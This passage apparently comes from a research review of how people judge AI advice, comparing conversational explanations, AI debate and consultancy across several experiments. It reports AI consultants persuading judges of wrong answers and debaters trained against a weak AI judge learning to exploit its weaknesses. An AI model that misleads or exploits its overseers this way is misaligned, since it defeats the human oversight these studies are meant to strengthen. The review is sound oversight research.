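Breaking the prediction into parts did expose one flaw. The model added 11 points for American applicants and took off 4 for Asian ones. Of the 48 people in the discussion group, 15 noticed the bias, including one who asked, "Why does their country matter?"

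Participants did not rate the discussion as significantly more demanding or effortful than the alternatives, although it took seven times as long as reading an explanation. They trusted the AI less, and they were less satisfied than people who worked alone. Across 100 cases this hard, the discussion would take about five and a half extra hours and prevent people from accepting about nine wrong recommendations, or roughly 38 extra minutes per error prevented. Judging first in Swaroop's rushed puzzles took nearly four extra minutes per error prevented.

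Conversation can also make overreliance worse. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Some explored the AI's reasons on a dashboard, and others asked a chat assistant about them. Both groups over-relied on the AI, and people did so more when a language model ran the assistant. The researchers suspect that its plausible answers gave people an illusion of understanding. Their assistant explained the AI's reasons, whereas Ma's system also asked people for their own and challenged them. That may account for the opposite results, but the tasks also differed, and neither experiment compared the two kinds of conversation.

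### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They argued that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so a debater who makes a false claim gives its opponent a chance to refute it. Unlike an AI critic in a group discussion, which only has to find fault with a recommendation, each debater must also defend its own answer.

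Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer the experimenters assigned it. The answer is wrong half the time. The judge can question the consultant, but nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge. The main difference is that an AI adviser in everyday use is normally right more than half the time.

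Suppose a judge who has not read a story has to decide whether one of its characters, Captain Ruiz, left a moon base because she was ill or because she was running from the police. A consultant arguing for illness accurately quotes her telling the doctor that she is too sick to stay. In a debate, the opponent can show the judge that this quotation is misleading by quoting the next paragraph, in which Ruiz has been practising her cough since the police ship landed. In a consultancy, the judge would have to suspect that such a passage existed and get the consultant to reveal it.

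### Experiments with stories the judge could not read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions of this kind about science-fiction stories. Nineteen people, including 12 from New York University's debating team, served as debaters, consultants and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants in some sessions. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software had verified.

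A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with stronger AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts and the software kept the one it rated most persuasive. The human judges were right 60% of the time without help and did better with either discussion or debate.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with consultancy |
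|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time because it was bad at defending false answers. In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from the consultant. An opponent can supply that evidence, which is probably why debate helped. When judges of human debates made mistakes, the honest debater had neglected important evidence 46% of the time.

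The comparison between human debates and consultancies was not fully controlled, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy several months after the debates began and the mix of participants changed over time. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs about 4% of the time. Khan's experiment assigned questions at random and found the same ten-point advantage, which makes the result more convincing. In that experiment, letting judges ask questions during a debate made no difference to their accuracy.

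### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used judges who, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, had reason to favour one answer. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, who assessed factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o served as debater and consultant and cited sources. The judges recorded an answer, took part in three rounds of argument, and answered again.

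Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Judges with mainstream views benefited most. They gave up a right answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges were also 4.7 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The published results also reveal how much the consultant influenced people when it was right and when it was wrong.

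| The consultant's answer | Judges who agreed before | Judges who agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 39% | 63% |

The consultant persuaded about as many people when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Overreliance was 63% and underreliance 16%. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from the consultant often triggered resistance, but judges switched about 60% of the time when it contradicted their first answer.

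*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test, with 507 participants and much stronger debaters. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as the speed of a supercomputer. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single copy.

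| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy misled as many as it corrected and left people more confident.

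Debate produced a statistically significant improvement, but the debate group started ten points behind the consultancy group and so had more mistakes to correct. Its final accuracy was also low. If 92 people had flipped coins, their score would have been at least this far from 50% about one time in six. Debate therefore seems to have protected people from being misled without making them reliable judges of the subject.

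Pooling judges' answers helped more than having them talk. Carro and colleagues combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers. The accuracy of these combined answers rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When other judges discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%, but their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

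### Whether the better argument is the true one

Debate helps only if the truth gives a debater an advantage. A skilled debater might win with a false answer, especially before a judge who cannot check the facts.

In Khan's tests with AI judges, the judges became more accurate as the AI debaters became more persuasive, because the debaters' skill helped them more when they were defending the right answer. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. When skilled people argued in place of GPT-4, Michael's human judges also became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

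Both experiments gave debaters verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them a dishonest debater could make up a different story, and a judge without the text couldn't tell. They also note that their models had already received training that tends to make them honest. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more convincing, at least to AI judges, when they argue for what they already believe. The side the model believes therefore has an advantage even when the model is mistaken.

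Training AIs to win debates could also teach them to exploit the judge. According to Carro's review of earlier work, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Mathematical guarantees for debate do not resolve this problem for human judges because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains, they assume an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim. A person may make mistakes when checking a claim, so the paper's own guarantees depend on how often that happens and how often a correctly performed check misses a false claim.

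### Whether debate helps a judge who has the facts

In the story experiments, the debaters' main advantage was access to a text that the judge could not see. People who can read the stories answer about 90% of questions about them correctly, so a judge with the text and enough time would have little need for a debate. Carro's review reports that when AI judges have the same information as the debaters, debate does not consistently beat answering the question directly. According to the same review, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

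Carro's own experiment is a partial reply, since it hid no text from the human judges, who still improved. But these judges were not experts and had agreed not to look anything up, while Claude had probably been trained on the relevant facts. AI judges, which could already answer most of the questions correctly, had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

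Debate is therefore more promising for a manager assessing a technical report than for a radiologist looking at the same scan as the AI, because an opposing AI can bring up facts the manager lacks. The radiologist may gain only a second interpretation of the same evidence, although the opposing AI could still point out something the radiologist overlooked.

### Equal time for a wrong answer

If an AI is usually right, having a second AI argue against it can weaken people's trust in good advice. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found this problem in fact-checking. ChatGPT either explained its own verdict or explained both why a claim was true and why it was false. Two-sided explanations reduced overreliance, but people were less accurate with them when the one-sided explanation would have been right. The two-sided explanations were also not significantly better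 than showing people only the passages a search had found.

Rahman's figures give an idea of when the price becomes too high. If *a* is the share of cases in which a single adviser is right, and people respond to it as they did to the consultant, their accuracy in per cent is:

84a + 37(1 − a)

With an adviser that is right 50% of the time, people would score about 61%, well below the 70% they achieved with debate. The scores would be equal if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. With an adviser that is right 90% of the time, people would score 79%, nine points more than with debate. They would probably trust such an adviser more than they trusted the consultant, which would widen the gap.

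The usual reply is that debate is meant for cases in which nobody knows how often the AI is right, or in which it may be trying to mislead. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case for that reason. But an organisation that has measured its AI's accuracy needs to compare debate with open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it considers correct, as an ordinary adviser would. *Confirmation bias* (2025) uses open consultancy in its experiments and cites criticism of using the forced version as a benchmark.

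Assigning the AIs to opposite sides also hides whether they would have agreed, so the judge can't learn anything from the fact that they disagree. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs, which gave the same answer in 55% of 682 cases. When the AIs agreed, teams switched to their answer more readily and underreliance fell substantially.

A designer could keep that information by asking both AIs for an answer first and holding a debate only when they differ. On those questions, the rule would have led to a debate in 45% of cases. It would miss any mistake that both AIs made, which is a particular risk when they are copies of the same model.
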